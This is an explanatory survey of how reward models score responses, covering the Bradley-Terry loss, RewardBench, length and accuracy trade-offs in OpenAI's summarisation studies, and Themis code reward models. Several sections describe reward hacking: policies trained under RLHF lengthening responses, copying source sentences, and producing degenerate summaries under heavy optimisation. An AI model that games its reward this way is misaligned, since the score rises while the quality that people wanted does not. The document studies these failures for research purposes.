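# Task-specific objectives in reward models and how to decompose them

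## How a reward model turns preferences into one score

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number representing how much people would prefer that response. Developers use reward models mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The single score has to reflect several qualities. People who compare two summaries of the same post care about brevity, coverage and accuracy, and people who compare two programs care whether the code works and whether a colleague could read it. An objective is any such quality that raises or lowers the score, whether or not anyone named it in training. A decomposition writes the score as a combination of parts that someone can describe and test separately. Whether the mixture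 of objectives changes with the task is an empirical question, and answering it requires some knowledge of where the score comes from.

### From text to a number

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) sorts reward models into three kinds. Discriminative models compute a score directly, generative models write a judgement in text, and in implicit models the reward is a function of the probabilities that a language model assigns to a response. Discriminative models are the easiest to decompose because one small calculation at the end of the network produces the score.

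To build a reward model, developers start with a trained language model and remove the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into predictions of the next word. OpenAI did this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The rest of the model, called the backbone, takes the prompt and response as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, at every token. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this list has 4,096 entries. The score depends only on the hidden state at the last token. These models compute each hidden state using only that token and the ones before it, so only the last hidden state can include information from the whole response, as *You Only Judge Once* (2026) explains.

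A linear reward head then converts that hidden state h into the score:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

Here x is the prompt and y the response. The head multiplies each entry of h by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b. This is still the usual design. *CRISP* (2026), for instance, describes two reward models that use this formula. In both, the head starts from random weights and is trained together with the backbone.

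The weight vector w is the reward direction. Moving the hidden state h along w raises the score, while moving it at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged, however much the response changes in other respects. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying the insides of reward models, treats w as the natural axis for every such study. However, only the last step is linear. The backbone that produces h is not, so a change deep inside the network does not necessarily change the score in proportion.

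*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes a statistical model from 1973 that, much like a reward model, predicted the outcomes of paired comparisons from a weighted sum of features. The researcher chose those features and knew what they were, whereas a reward model's backbone learns unnamed features.

Some reward models have no single reward direction. Their head is nonlinear, so the direction that raises the score can differ from one response to the next, and methods that rely on a fixed w need adapting. *BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models for images and text, found that a two-layer head gave the best results of the heads it compared and a one-layer linear head gave the worst.

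### The Bradley–Terry loss

The training data are preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Nobody supplies a target score. The link between scores and choices comes from a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item i has a strength p_i above zero, and the probability that i beats j is p_i / (p_i + p_j). Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the derivation from there. Write each strength as e raised to a score r, and the probability becomes a logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

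P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the pairs.

Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) = 1 / (1 + 0.223), or about 0.82. This is in effect the model's predicted probability that a person would pick the first response, equivalent to odds of roughly 4.5 to 1, and the loss on this pair is 0.20. If the annotator had picked the other response, the same scores would have given a probability of 0.18 for that choice and a loss of 1.70. The size of the gradient on the score difference is proportional to the probability that the model assigned to the wrong outcome (0.18 in the first case, 0.82 in the second), so training adjusts the scores most on pairs that the model orders wrongly.

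Now add to every score an amount c(x) that depends on the prompt and not on the response. The difference becomes

[r(x, y_chosen) + c(x)] − [r(x, y_rejected) + c(x)] = r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)

and the loss is exactly what it was. One could add 100 to every summary of a given post, subtract 7 from every solution to a given programming problem, and fit the training data equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, proves this as a proposition, and Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, call the model "underdetermined" for this reason.

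Later training does not determine the offset either. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that two reward functions that differ only by such an offset lead to the same best language model under the usual RLHF objective. That model weights each response by an exponential of its reward and divides by the total over all responses to the prompt, so an offset shared by all of them cancels.

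Scores of 3.2 for a summary and 1.1 for a program therefore don't show that the summary is better or that the reward model favors summaries. Published scores have often been shifted by one constant for the whole model, which doesn't remove the separate unknown offset for each prompt. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) shifted its scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero, and OpenAI's instruction-following project did much the same with its demonstrations. Comparing raw scores between reward models is even less reliable because their scales also differ. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) divides by the standard deviation of each model's scores before comparing margins.

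Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero, which removes the freedom to add a different constant to each prompt's scores. They note that models trained on labels for single responses never had this freedom. Training on comparisons between responses to different prompts would also constrain the constants relative to one another. For an ordinary reward model, however, evidence about objectives has to come from score differences between responses to the same prompt, such as a shorter and a longer summary of one post, or a working and a broken solution to one problem. These differences have the same meaning across tasks, so a gap of 1.5 predicts an 82% preference for the higher-scoring response whether the responses are summaries or programs, although the prediction may be better calibrated in one domain than in the other.

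Even within a prompt, a single preference is weak evidence of which qualities the rater values. If the chosen summary is both shorter and more accurate, weight on brevity and weight on accuracy explain the choice equally well. Separating the two explanations requires pairs in which neither summary is both shorter and more accurate. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when human preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry form exactly, the best-fitting reward also depends on which responses were compared. Human preferences can be circular, for example (A over B, B over C, C over A), and no set of single scores can reproduce that. Some of a reward model's apparent preferences may therefore come from how the responses were sampled.

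### What it means for an objective to be "in" a reward model

The claim that a reward model contains a conciseness objective could mean that annotators were told to favour concise responses, that the score rises when a response gets more concise and nothing else changes, or that some component inside the network represents conciseness. The evidence for these claims comes from the labelling guide, the scores of edited responses, and the hidden states, respectively, and establishing one claim does not establish the others.

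Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries that faithfully convey the original post to someone who has not read it. They trained their labellers closely because researchers on an earlier project had reported that labellers were judging something other than the intended quality. After this training, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic instead mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. In both cases, the instructions given to annotators affect the score only through the annotators' choices and whatever pattern training picks up from them.

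A reward model may learn a pattern that nobody intended. In *reWordBench*, a test of how reward models cope with reworded inputs, changing only the format of the answer to mathematical problems could lower ranking accuracy from above 95% to 73%. Annotators were presumably not instructed to favour one format that strongly. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trace familiar biases, including those towards length and sycophancy (agreeing with the user), to spurious correlations, which involve qualities that accompany the preferred responses without being the reason for the preference.

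A reward model can represent a property of a response without using it in the score. The backbone began as a general language model, so its hidden state may well encode a response's topic, language or length for reasons unrelated to reward. If the direction that encodes length is orthogonal to w, an investigator can read length perfectly from the final hidden state even though that direction doesn't affect the score. The score can also depend on conciseness through many small contributions, without any single component that represents conciseness. Even a large direct contribution from a component doesn't show that the score depends on that component. Nadaf measured both direct contribution and dependence in two 8-billion-parameter reward models, on about 695 preference pairs each, by first calculating how much each component added to the score, then replacing the component's activation with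 the one from the other response and recording the change. The rank correlation between the two measures was −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other, whereas it would be well above zero if the first predicted the second. Two models are a small sample, but the result is enough to show that the two measures aren't interchangeable.

### Why a wrong weight gets exploited

In RLHF, the language model generates a response, the reward model scores it, and training shifts the language model towards responses that score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Developers also use reward models to select training data and to pick the best of several responses at the time of use. All of these procedures search for high scores and find the easiest way to reach them. If the reward model gives length slightly too much weight, the error may hardly matter on ordinary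 pairs, where the longer response is often better. But adding words is easier than adding substance, so training makes responses longer until they no longer resemble anything in the preference data. This is reward hacking, in which the score rises but the quality it should represent does not. The penalty limits how far the language model can drift, but it does not correct the weight on length. The form of reward hacking depends on the task. Eisenstein and colleagues found that summarisation models became too terse when trained for factual accuracy and too wordy when trained for summary quality, while assistants trained for helpfulness overused stock answer formats. Combining several reward models reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the combined models shared the same errors.

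### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

Most work on reward models reports results on one of two public tests. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains prompts with one chosen and one rejected response each. A reward model scores the two responses separately and gets the item right if the chosen one scores higher, so guessing yields 50%. The offset problem does not arise because the test only compares responses to the same prompt. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In most domains, each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%.

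| Test | Section | Items | What separates the better response from the worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat | 358 | A strong answer against a clearly weaker one |
| RewardBench | Chat Hard | 456 | An answer that fits the instruction against one that is subtly off |
| RewardBench | Safety | 740 | A refusal against harmful text, or a proper answer against a needless refusal |
| RewardBench | Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct against buggy code in six programming languages; correct against faulty mathematics |
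| RewardBench | Prior Sets | about 17,200 | Preferences from older datasets, including 9,000 summary comparisons |
| RewardBench 2 | Factuality | 475 | Accurate statements against factual errors |
| RewardBench 2 | Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeying a checkable constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| RewardBench 2 | Math | 183 | A correct against an incorrect solution |
| RewardBench 2 | Safety | 450 | Correctly complying or declining |
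| RewardBench 2 | Focus | 495 | An on-topic answer against off-topic ones |
| RewardBench 2 | Ties | 102 | Any of several correct answers against all incorrect ones |

Leading models on the first test score 20 or more points lower on the second. Some of that drop comes from the format. If a model scores the chosen response above each rejected response 90% of the time, with independent errors, it scores the chosen response above all three only 73% of the time. The rest of the drop reflects harder material. The best model in the 2025 results averaged 84.1, with 98.4 on Focus and 66.3 on precise instruction following. Malik and colleagues found that one preference dataset helped most with focus and safety and another with factuality, while performance in mathematics depended mainly on the starting language model.

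Some sections give better evidence about objectives than others. A correct program and a buggy version of it may differ in little besides the bug, so a higher score for the correct one is some evidence that the reward model rewards correctness. One of the chat subsets compares responses from GPT-4 Turbo with responses from a 7-billion-parameter model, and these differ in almost everything, so it is hard to tell which differences affected the score. RewardBench 2 has no section for code or for summaries. Reward models with equal accuracy can also weight objectives differently. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task and size whose accuracy on held-out pairs barely varied, yet two models that differed in the random seed of their pretraining would pick a different best summary out of 16 more than half the time.

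### Ways to take the score apart

Accuracy on pairs shows which response wins, and decomposition methods try to show why.

- Developers can build the parts in, with one score per named objective and a gating network that sets the weights from the prompt, as in ArmoRM, a model with 19 objectives.
- They can also write the criteria down in words, have a language model judge each one, and combine the verdicts.
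- Response editing changes one quality of a response, holds the others as steady as possible and measures how far the score moves.
- Probes test whether hidden states carry a given piece of information, and principal component analysis finds the directions along which those states vary most.
- A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few active features from a large learned dictionary, and the reward direction then gives each feature a weight in the score.
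- Attribution reads off what a layer or neuron adds to the score directly, whereas activation patching and ablation replace the component's activation or switch it off and measure what changes.

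## What reward models for summaries reward: brevity, coverage and accuracy

A good summary is short, includes the important points and contains nothing false. These qualities compete because adding a point makes the summary longer, and compressing a sentence can change its meaning. In two studies, from 2019 and 2020, OpenAI trained reward models on people's choices between summaries. It published the labelling instructions and tests of the results for both, so readers can compare what the labellers judged with what the models learned.

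### What the labellers judged

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used up to 60,000 labels per model. For each label, a labeller picked the best of four summaries of a Reddit post from the TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") dataset or a news article from CNN or the Daily Mail. The instructions described a good summary as useful, accurate about the important points and understandable on its own, and a bad one as including information that the source lacks. They did not mention length. Labellers recorded only their overall choice, without rating coverage or accuracy separately. Even the researchers picked the same summary only about 60% of the time, against 25% for random choice. A researcher and a hired labeller agreed on 38% or 46% of Reddit posts (the paper's table and text differ).

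Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons, each between two summaries of the same Reddit post. They gave labellers six criteria, in descending order of weight: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. Before reading the post, labellers wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities that someone who knew the post might miss.

For evaluation, labellers also scored summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, but not separately on conciseness. Coverage scores closely tracked overall scores across the models, and training on human feedback improved coverage most. These ratings are good evidence of what the labellers valued, but the reward model trained only on the comparisons.

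In one of those comparisons, a woman had written about her anxiety over shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. One summary gave the general situation but attributed to her a doubt she had not expressed. The other was accurate but left out most of the post. Four labellers chose the first and three chose the second. The researchers picked this case to illustrate the trade-off between accuracy and coverage, so it isn't evidence of how common such splits are. But a reward model trained on any one of those seven labels would receive no information about this conflict.

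### Accuracy by copying

Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers with reinforcement learning against their reward model, and the resulting models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. Copying made the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 from each dataset and found no unsupported statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. Labellers preferred the copying model's output to the human-written summaries for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But they slightly preferred the first three sentences of the text to the copying model's output, choosing them 55% of the time on Reddit and 60% on news.

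Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations for the copying. Copying may be the easiest way to be accurate, and the labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy and none to penalise copying. Alternatively, some labellers may have checked for copying because it made the work faster. The researchers used the second explanation to account for the lopsided victories over human-written summaries, and said they missed the problem because labels were arriving continuously during training. Both explanations predict much the same labels, because copied sentences are usually accurate, so the reward model could have learned to reward accuracy, copying or both.

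The trained model opened its summary with the first three words of the post 28% of the time overall, but only 0.2% of the time when the post began with a greeting or filler such as "hi" or "okay". This selectivity may not have come from the reward model, since the original language model also skipped these openings.

The starting model also affected how much the summariser copied. When Ziegler and colleagues began reinforcement learning from a model already trained on human-written summaries, it copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news. Human feedback did not increase copying in the later study by Stiennon and colleagues, where 46% of the larger summariser's word pairs followed the source after reinforcement learning, compared with 49% before. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers more closely, but they also changed the model size and the starting model,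 so better labelling alone can't account for the difference between the studies.

### Why length and coverage are hard to separate

Longer summaries have room for more points. If labellers prefer coverage, the longer summary will tend to win, and a reward model can fit many of their choices by rewarding length. Suppose each important point in a post takes ten tokens to state, and labellers choose the fuller summary in three pairs. A reward model could then fit all three choices by rewarding either length or coverage.

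| Pair | Chosen summary | Rejected summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 points, 40 tokens | 2 points, 20 tokens |
| 2 | 3 points, 30 tokens | 2 points, 20 tokens |
| 3 | 4 points, 40 tokens | 3 points, 30 tokens |

Let the score be a weighted sum of coverage and length:

r = a · (points) + b · (tokens / 10)

In each pair, the two summaries differ by the same amount d on both measures (2 in the first pair, 1 in the others). The score difference is therefore (a + b) · d, and the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the sum a + b. A model that rewards coverage alone (a = 1, b = 0) and a model that rewards length alone (a = 0, b = 1) both give the labellers' choices probabilities of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.73. A model that penalises length (a = 2, b = −1) gives the same probabilities, so these labels cannot even show whether the weight on length is positive or negative.

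In another hypothetical pair, both summaries state the same three points, one in 30 tokens and the other in 45, and the labeller picks the shorter one.

| What the score rewards | a | b | Short score minus long score | Predicted chance of choosing the short one | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Length only | 0 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.18 | 1.70 |
| Coverage, with a penalty for length | 2 | −1 | +1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |

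The new pair depends only on b, and the old pairs depend only on a + b, so together they carry information about both weights. A single label would be weak evidence, since the labellers in the 2020 study agreed with each other on only 72% of comparisons. A reward model would need many such pairs, and ordinary summary comparisons will not reliably include them unless someone deliberately collects them.

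Length only weakly predicts which summary people prefer, but a network can compute it very easily. When Stiennon and colleagues had labellers compare two summaries from the same model, the labellers chose the longer one only 54% to 57% of the time for Reddit posts and 62% of the time for news articles.

### What edited summaries revealed

Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits, then checked how often the reward model and other people preferred the edited version. Some of these pairs come close to the missing kind, because the edit improved the summary while shortening it.

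| Effect of the improving edit on length | 1.3-billion-parameter reward model prefers the edit | 6.7-billion-parameter reward model prefers the edit | People prefer the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 63.6% | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| Longer | 86.8% | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| All edits | 81.2% | 83.7% | 85.6% |

The paper's main text gives slightly different figures for the shortening edits, 62.6% for the larger model and 76.4% for people. On either set of figures, the larger model matched people when the improvement made the summary longer and fell 10 to 14 points behind when it made the summary shorter. People also favoured the shortening edits less often than the lengthening ones, perhaps because the shortening edits were smaller improvements, so the model's results should be compared with theirs. The gap between them is good evidence that the reward model gave length more weight than people did.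 The averages also imply that people trying to improve these summaries made them longer about three quarters of the time.

Another test varied length with almost no change in content by comparing a post's title with the same title written twice. The smaller reward model preferred the single title 84.6% of the time, but the larger one did so only 58.4% of the time, although it was more accurate overall. Repeating a title adds no coverage, so here the larger model only weakly favored leaving out redundant text.

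The evidence on accuracy is better. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, keeping its length and most of its wording, the larger model preferred the original about 97% of the time and the smaller one about 93%. However, reversing who did what to whom is a serious error, so this test doesn't show that the models would catch subtler made-up details.

Stiennon and colleagues also tried to remove the effect of length from their main result. They fitted a logistic regression that predicted the labellers' choice from which model wrote each summary and the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths, then set that ratio to one. The larger summariser's win rate against human-written summaries fell by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65%. For this model, length explained about a third of the advantage of human feedback over ordinary supervised training. The correction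 probably removes too much, because when a summary wins by using extra words to make an extra point, the regression can attribute some of that legitimate gain to length.

### What happened under hard optimisation

Stiennon and colleagues tested where the reward model would fail by training a series of summarisers against an earlier version of it, with progressively weaker penalties for moving away from the starting model. Labellers judged that light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, they preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries got worse as their predicted quality rose.

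The summaries from the extreme end were long and strange. Most described someone who "stubbornly" did or refused to do something, followed by a row of question marks, a list of harms and a misspelt plea for help. They still conveyed the rough gist of the post. The KL divergence from the starting model, which measures how far training had moved the summariser, was 250, compared with 14 and 18 for the two final summarisers. Nobody would have used these summaries, but they indicate what the reward model had learned to score highly.

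The plea for help probably comes from the dataset. About two thirds of the posts were about relationships, many of them requests for advice, and labellers were instructed to consider whether a summary served the same purpose as its post. A closing question therefore often made a summary better. Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to human-written summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where the question was pointless. The smaller reward model preferred the version with the question about 66% of the time, while the larger one preferred the original 75% of the time. So even within summarisation, the smaller model applied a preference that suited requests for advice to posts where it made no sense.

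### Brevity by rule and brevity by preference

Both projects produced short summaries, but much of that brevity came from rules the designers imposed. Ziegler and colleagues cut every summary at a line break between its 55th and 75th tokens before showing it to a labeller. During reinforcement learning, a summary without a line break in that range got a fixed score of −1. They had scaled the reward model so that the starting model's summaries averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so this score was one standard deviation below that average. Because labellers saw only summaries cut within that range, they never compared a 20-token summary with a 70-token one, and the reward model had little opportunity to learn a preference for brevity, even if the labellers had one.

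Stiennon and colleagues limited summaries to 48 tokens and used only human-written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens for supervised training. Their summarisers tended towards the upper end of the permitted range, whereas a reward for brevity would have pushed them towards the lower end.

When applied to news, the larger Reddit-trained summariser still wrote briefly, averaging 175 characters per summary against 314 for the human-written summaries of the same articles. Neither the labellers nor the reward model favoured this brevity. Labellers' overall ratings of the summariser's output rose by 0.87 points on the seven-point scale for every additional 100 characters, and the reward model preferred the longer of two news summaries 65% of the time. Short output can come from a length limit, the starting model or the penalty for moving away from that model, so a claim that a reward model rewards brevity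 needs support from the reward model's own scores on summaries of different lengths.

### The same problem outside summarisation

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the improvement in reward from RLHF came from longer responses. They used 7-billion-parameter Llama models on web questions, technical questions and dialogue. They did not test summarisation, but the method would apply to it. They grouped responses by length into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each band before and after reinforcement learning. Gains within bands made up 2% of the total improvement for web questions, 27% for dialogue and 53% for technical questions. The rest came from responses moving into longer bands. The result for technical questions may look better than it was, because those responses were already near the maximum length when training began,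 which left little room for gains from length.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded responses only for approaching a target length. On web questions, language models acting as judges preferred the model trained with this formula to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained with the original reward model. In dialogue the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges may have favoured longer responses, which weakens the comparison.

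In the web-question data, people had preferred the longer response in only 55.7% of pairs, yet the correlation between length and reward across responses to the same question was 0.72. The reward models' most confident predictions, including the wrong ones, tended to follow length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often, the correlation for web questions vanished, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. In dialogue, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Balancing worked better on technical questions, where the correlation also vanished but accuracy stayed well above chance, falling from 70% to 61.9%. The language model trained against this balanced reward model wrote shorter answers, which simulated judges preferred to those from standard training 57% of the time. The reward models' dependence on length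 therefore varied with the data, even though they shared a base model and training method.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces the correlation with length from Stiennon and colleagues' work to this year's reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests for this correlation in general-purpose models, using the kind of response editing described later.

### Separate rewards for faithfulness and completeness

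Removing all correlation between reward and length would not necessarily improve a reward model for summaries. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often rate thorough summaries above brief, vague ones, so some positive correlation may be appropriate. *Reward Bias Substitution* also warns that suppressing length uniformly can remove informative content. Methods that subtract verbosity from a score (see the section on separate scores) need to account for this.

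*ReFeed* (2025), a method for revising summaries, offers a better definition of conciseness. It measures faithfulness by whether each sentence contains a factual error, completeness by how many of the source's key facts are missing, and conciseness by whether each sentence contains key facts without unnecessary detail. By this definition, a long summary can be more concise than a ten-word one that contains no key facts. *ReFeed* also cites a benchmark in which language models remained strong on faithfulness but often did worse on completeness and conciseness in certain domains. Rewarding faithfulness alone would leave those weaknesses in place, and it could make completeness worse, because Eisenstein and colleagues found that summarisers became too terse when trained for factual accuracy.

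Much recent work concentrates on faithfulness, which reward models learn poorly from overall preferences. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) cite findings that preference datasets often fail to reflect factual errors, even when annotators are told to consider them. They therefore build preference pairs that differ little except in their facts. For each source text, a language model generates two similarly worded summaries, for instance the two most probable candidates from the same search. Two automatic metrics then score both summaries: one measures how close their meaning is to the source, and the other estimates whether the source logically supports them. Because the metrics use different scales, Ye and colleagues record only which summary each metric scores higher, and they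 discard every pair on which the metrics disagree.

This works like the added pair in the worked example, where accuracy varies while length and style stay nearly the same. Ye and colleagues report consistent gains in factuality on Reddit posts and news for models of 406 million to 7 billion parameters. They train the summariser directly on the preferences, so the reward is implicit and there is no separate reward model to examine. *Beyond Overlap Metrics* (2026) keeps an explicit reward for summaries of dialogues. The model writes a group of candidates, and training favours those with higher rewards relative to the group. The aim is to make summaries informative, factually consistent and acceptable to people.

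These methods choose their objectives in advance, so their success does not show how a reward model trained on ordinary preferences weighs accuracy against coverage. They also depend on their metrics, and requiring two metrics to agree removes many errors that only one makes, but not errors that both make. A summary made of sentences copied from the source would probably score well on both of Ye and colleagues' metrics, and the 2019 summarisers also became accurate by copying.

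## What reward models for code and mathematics reward: correctness, efficiency and style

Researchers can run a program against tests, and many mathematical problems have a known answer. They can therefore compare a reward model's score in these domains with something close to the truth, whereas for summaries they had only other people's opinions. Developers can also replace the reward model with a script that gives a response one point if the program passes every test, or if the final number matches the known answer, and zero otherwise. According to *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026), most reinforcement learning for code generation gets its rewards by running tests.

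### Where tests run out

Testing code requires someone to write the tests, and tests written by language models are often brittle or wrong. The code also has to run by itself, but most real code depends on other files and libraries. Languages such as Go, Rust and Swift compile whole modules at a time, so most isolated snippets can't be run.

Even good tests cover only part of what a programmer wants. Measurements of running time are noisy outside a tightly controlled environment. Static analysers, which scan code for known dangerous patterns, miss security holes that depend on how the rest of the program works. No test checks whether a colleague could follow the code. The share of tests passed is also a poor basis for partial credit, because one misplaced character can make an almost correct program fail all of them. A learned reward model can score code in all these cases, but its scores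 are sometimes wrong.

### Themis: one score, five criteria

Paul and colleagues released a benchmark, training data and a family of reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They cover functional correctness, execution speed, memory efficiency, readability and maintainability, and security, for code in C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby.

Many of the pairs come from GitHub commits, each of which supplies a version of the code from before a change and one from after it. The researchers kept commits that altered a single file, trained a classifier for each criterion to find likely candidates, and used several language models to discard changes with more than one purpose. For the benchmark, they also required that the project had accepted the change and never reverted it. The improved version became the chosen response. Since commits don't come with prompts, a language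 model wrote a plausible request for each pair.

The other benchmark pairs came from existing datasets and include contest programs with measured running times and programs with bugs inserted by hand. The benchmark has about 8,900 pairs, and the training set has over 350,000. The training set's commits are older than the benchmark's and come from different projects.

Themis models take the criterion from a text instruction placed before the user's request. During training, 65% of the pairs came with a description of one criterion, 20% with a description of all five and 15% with none. The model produces a single score, which can differ for the same program depending on the instruction. ArmoRM, by contrast, has five separate objectives for code (see the section on separate scores).

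The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ordered correctly, where guessing would yield 50%.

| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B (general) | 87.7 | 67.1 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 78.3 |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward (general) | 88.8 | 61.3 | 66.4 | 65.8 | 73.3 |
| AceMath-72B-RM (mathematics) | 84.8 | 61.7 | 53.3 | 59.2 | 56.2 |
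| AceCodeRM-32B (code, trained on test results) | 73.7 | 57.9 | 40.5 | 46.4 | 49.6 |
| Themis-RM-0.6B | 77.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3 | 85.0 | 95.2 | 87.6 | 94.6 |

General reward models judge correctness fairly well and are worst at judging speed. The mathematics model nearly matches them on correctness but is close to guessing on memory and security. AceCodeRM-32B scores below chance on memory by more than sampling error would explain, even with only 289 pairs, so it tends to favour the version that uses more memory. For most models, results varied modestly between programming languages.

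Themis models have an advantage in this comparison because the same procedure produced many of their training pairs and many of the test pairs. A model could learn features common to recently revised code, which would help it on both. The labels also differ in quality. Measured running times support most of the speed labels, while the labels for 1,371 of the 1,499 readability pairs are based on a commit whose purpose several language models agreed on. High accuracy on readability therefore means agreement with those models' judgement of the commit.

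Naming the criterion helped only slightly. The 8-billion-parameter Themis model averaged 89.8% with the right criterion in the instruction and 88.2% with all five listed. A version trained without any criteria averaged 87.9%. The largest gain over that version was on readability, from 82.1% to 86.1%. I think the differences are so small because of how the benchmark was constructed.

Each commit pair in the benchmark changes one quality and leaves the others roughly the same, so the qualities seldom conflict within a pair. The benchmark therefore shows whether a blended score responds to each quality, but not how the score weighs one against another.

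Training on one criterion at a time shows how far the criteria overlap. An 8-billion-parameter model trained only on correctness pairs scored 90.3% on correctness, 75.6% on security, 62.3% on readability and 58.8% on speed. One trained only on readability pairs scored higher on correctness (76.6%) than on readability itself (71.1%). Paul and colleagues point out that improvements in criteria other than correctness often coincide with changes to what the code does. Merging the five single-criterion models into one produced a model that averaged only 77.1%, probably because the Bradley–Terry loss had left their scores on different scales.

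### A correct program against a readable one

Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the largest number in a non-empty list. The first program is terse and correct:

```
def largest(a):
    m = a[0]
    for x in a: m = x if x > m else m
    return m
```

The second has clear names and comments:

```
def largest(numbers):
    """Return the largest number in a non-empty list."""
    # Start at zero and keep any larger number.
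    largest_so_far = 0
    for number in numbers:
        if number > largest_so_far:
            largest_so_far = number
    return largest_so_far
```

The commented program fails when every number is negative. For a list containing −5 and −2, it returns 0, while the terse program correctly returns −2. If one test in ten uses such a list, the commented program passes 90% of the tests, but an all-or-nothing reward gives it zero. If no test uses such a list, both programs get full marks.

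Now suppose that a learned correctness score gives the terse program 2.0 and the commented one 0.5, and that a readability score gives them 0 and 2.0. A blended score puts weight w on correctness and 1 − w on readability, so the terse program's lead is

1.5w − 2(1 − w) = 3.5w − 2

| Score | Terse program's lead | Predicted chance of preferring the terse program |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | +1.5 | 0.82 |
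| Readability only | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| Blend, w = 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.44 |
| Blend, w = 0.8 | +0.8 | 0.69 |

The blend favours the correct program only if w is above 0.57. That threshold depends on how much the bug lowers the correctness score. If the commented program trailed by only 0.3 on correctness, w would have to exceed 0.87. A small gap is realistic, because Paul and colleagues found that most reward models could not reliably separate programs that pass nearly all the tests from programs that pass every one, although they had only 37 such pairs. If a blended score ranks the commented program higher, the cause could therefore be a low weight on correctness or a correctness score that detects bugs poorly, and the two cannot be distinguished from the blended score alone.

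### Learned scores against executed tests

Choosing between two programs is easier than finding the correct ones among many. Paul and colleagues collected 40 solutions to each of a set of contest problems in C++, Java and Python, ran them all against tests, and checked how well reward models picked out the fully correct ones. Themis-RM-32B scored 97% to 99% on a measure of whether correct solutions appeared among the ten it rated highest. Athene-RM-70B scored only 25% to 29%, and its ranking of the 40 solutions had almost no correlation with the test results, although it had chosen the better program in 88% of the pairs that tested correctness. Even Themis-RM-32B's ranking had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the test results.

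Another test used pairs of correct and incorrect programs altered with tricks known to mislead automatic judges. Themis-RM-32B ranked 81% to 83% of these pairs correctly. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a general model, ranked about 57% correctly, compared with 87% of the ordinary correctness pairs. The two tests use different programs, so the tricks may not account for the whole drop, but a score that depended only on whether the code works would not be affected by the tricks.

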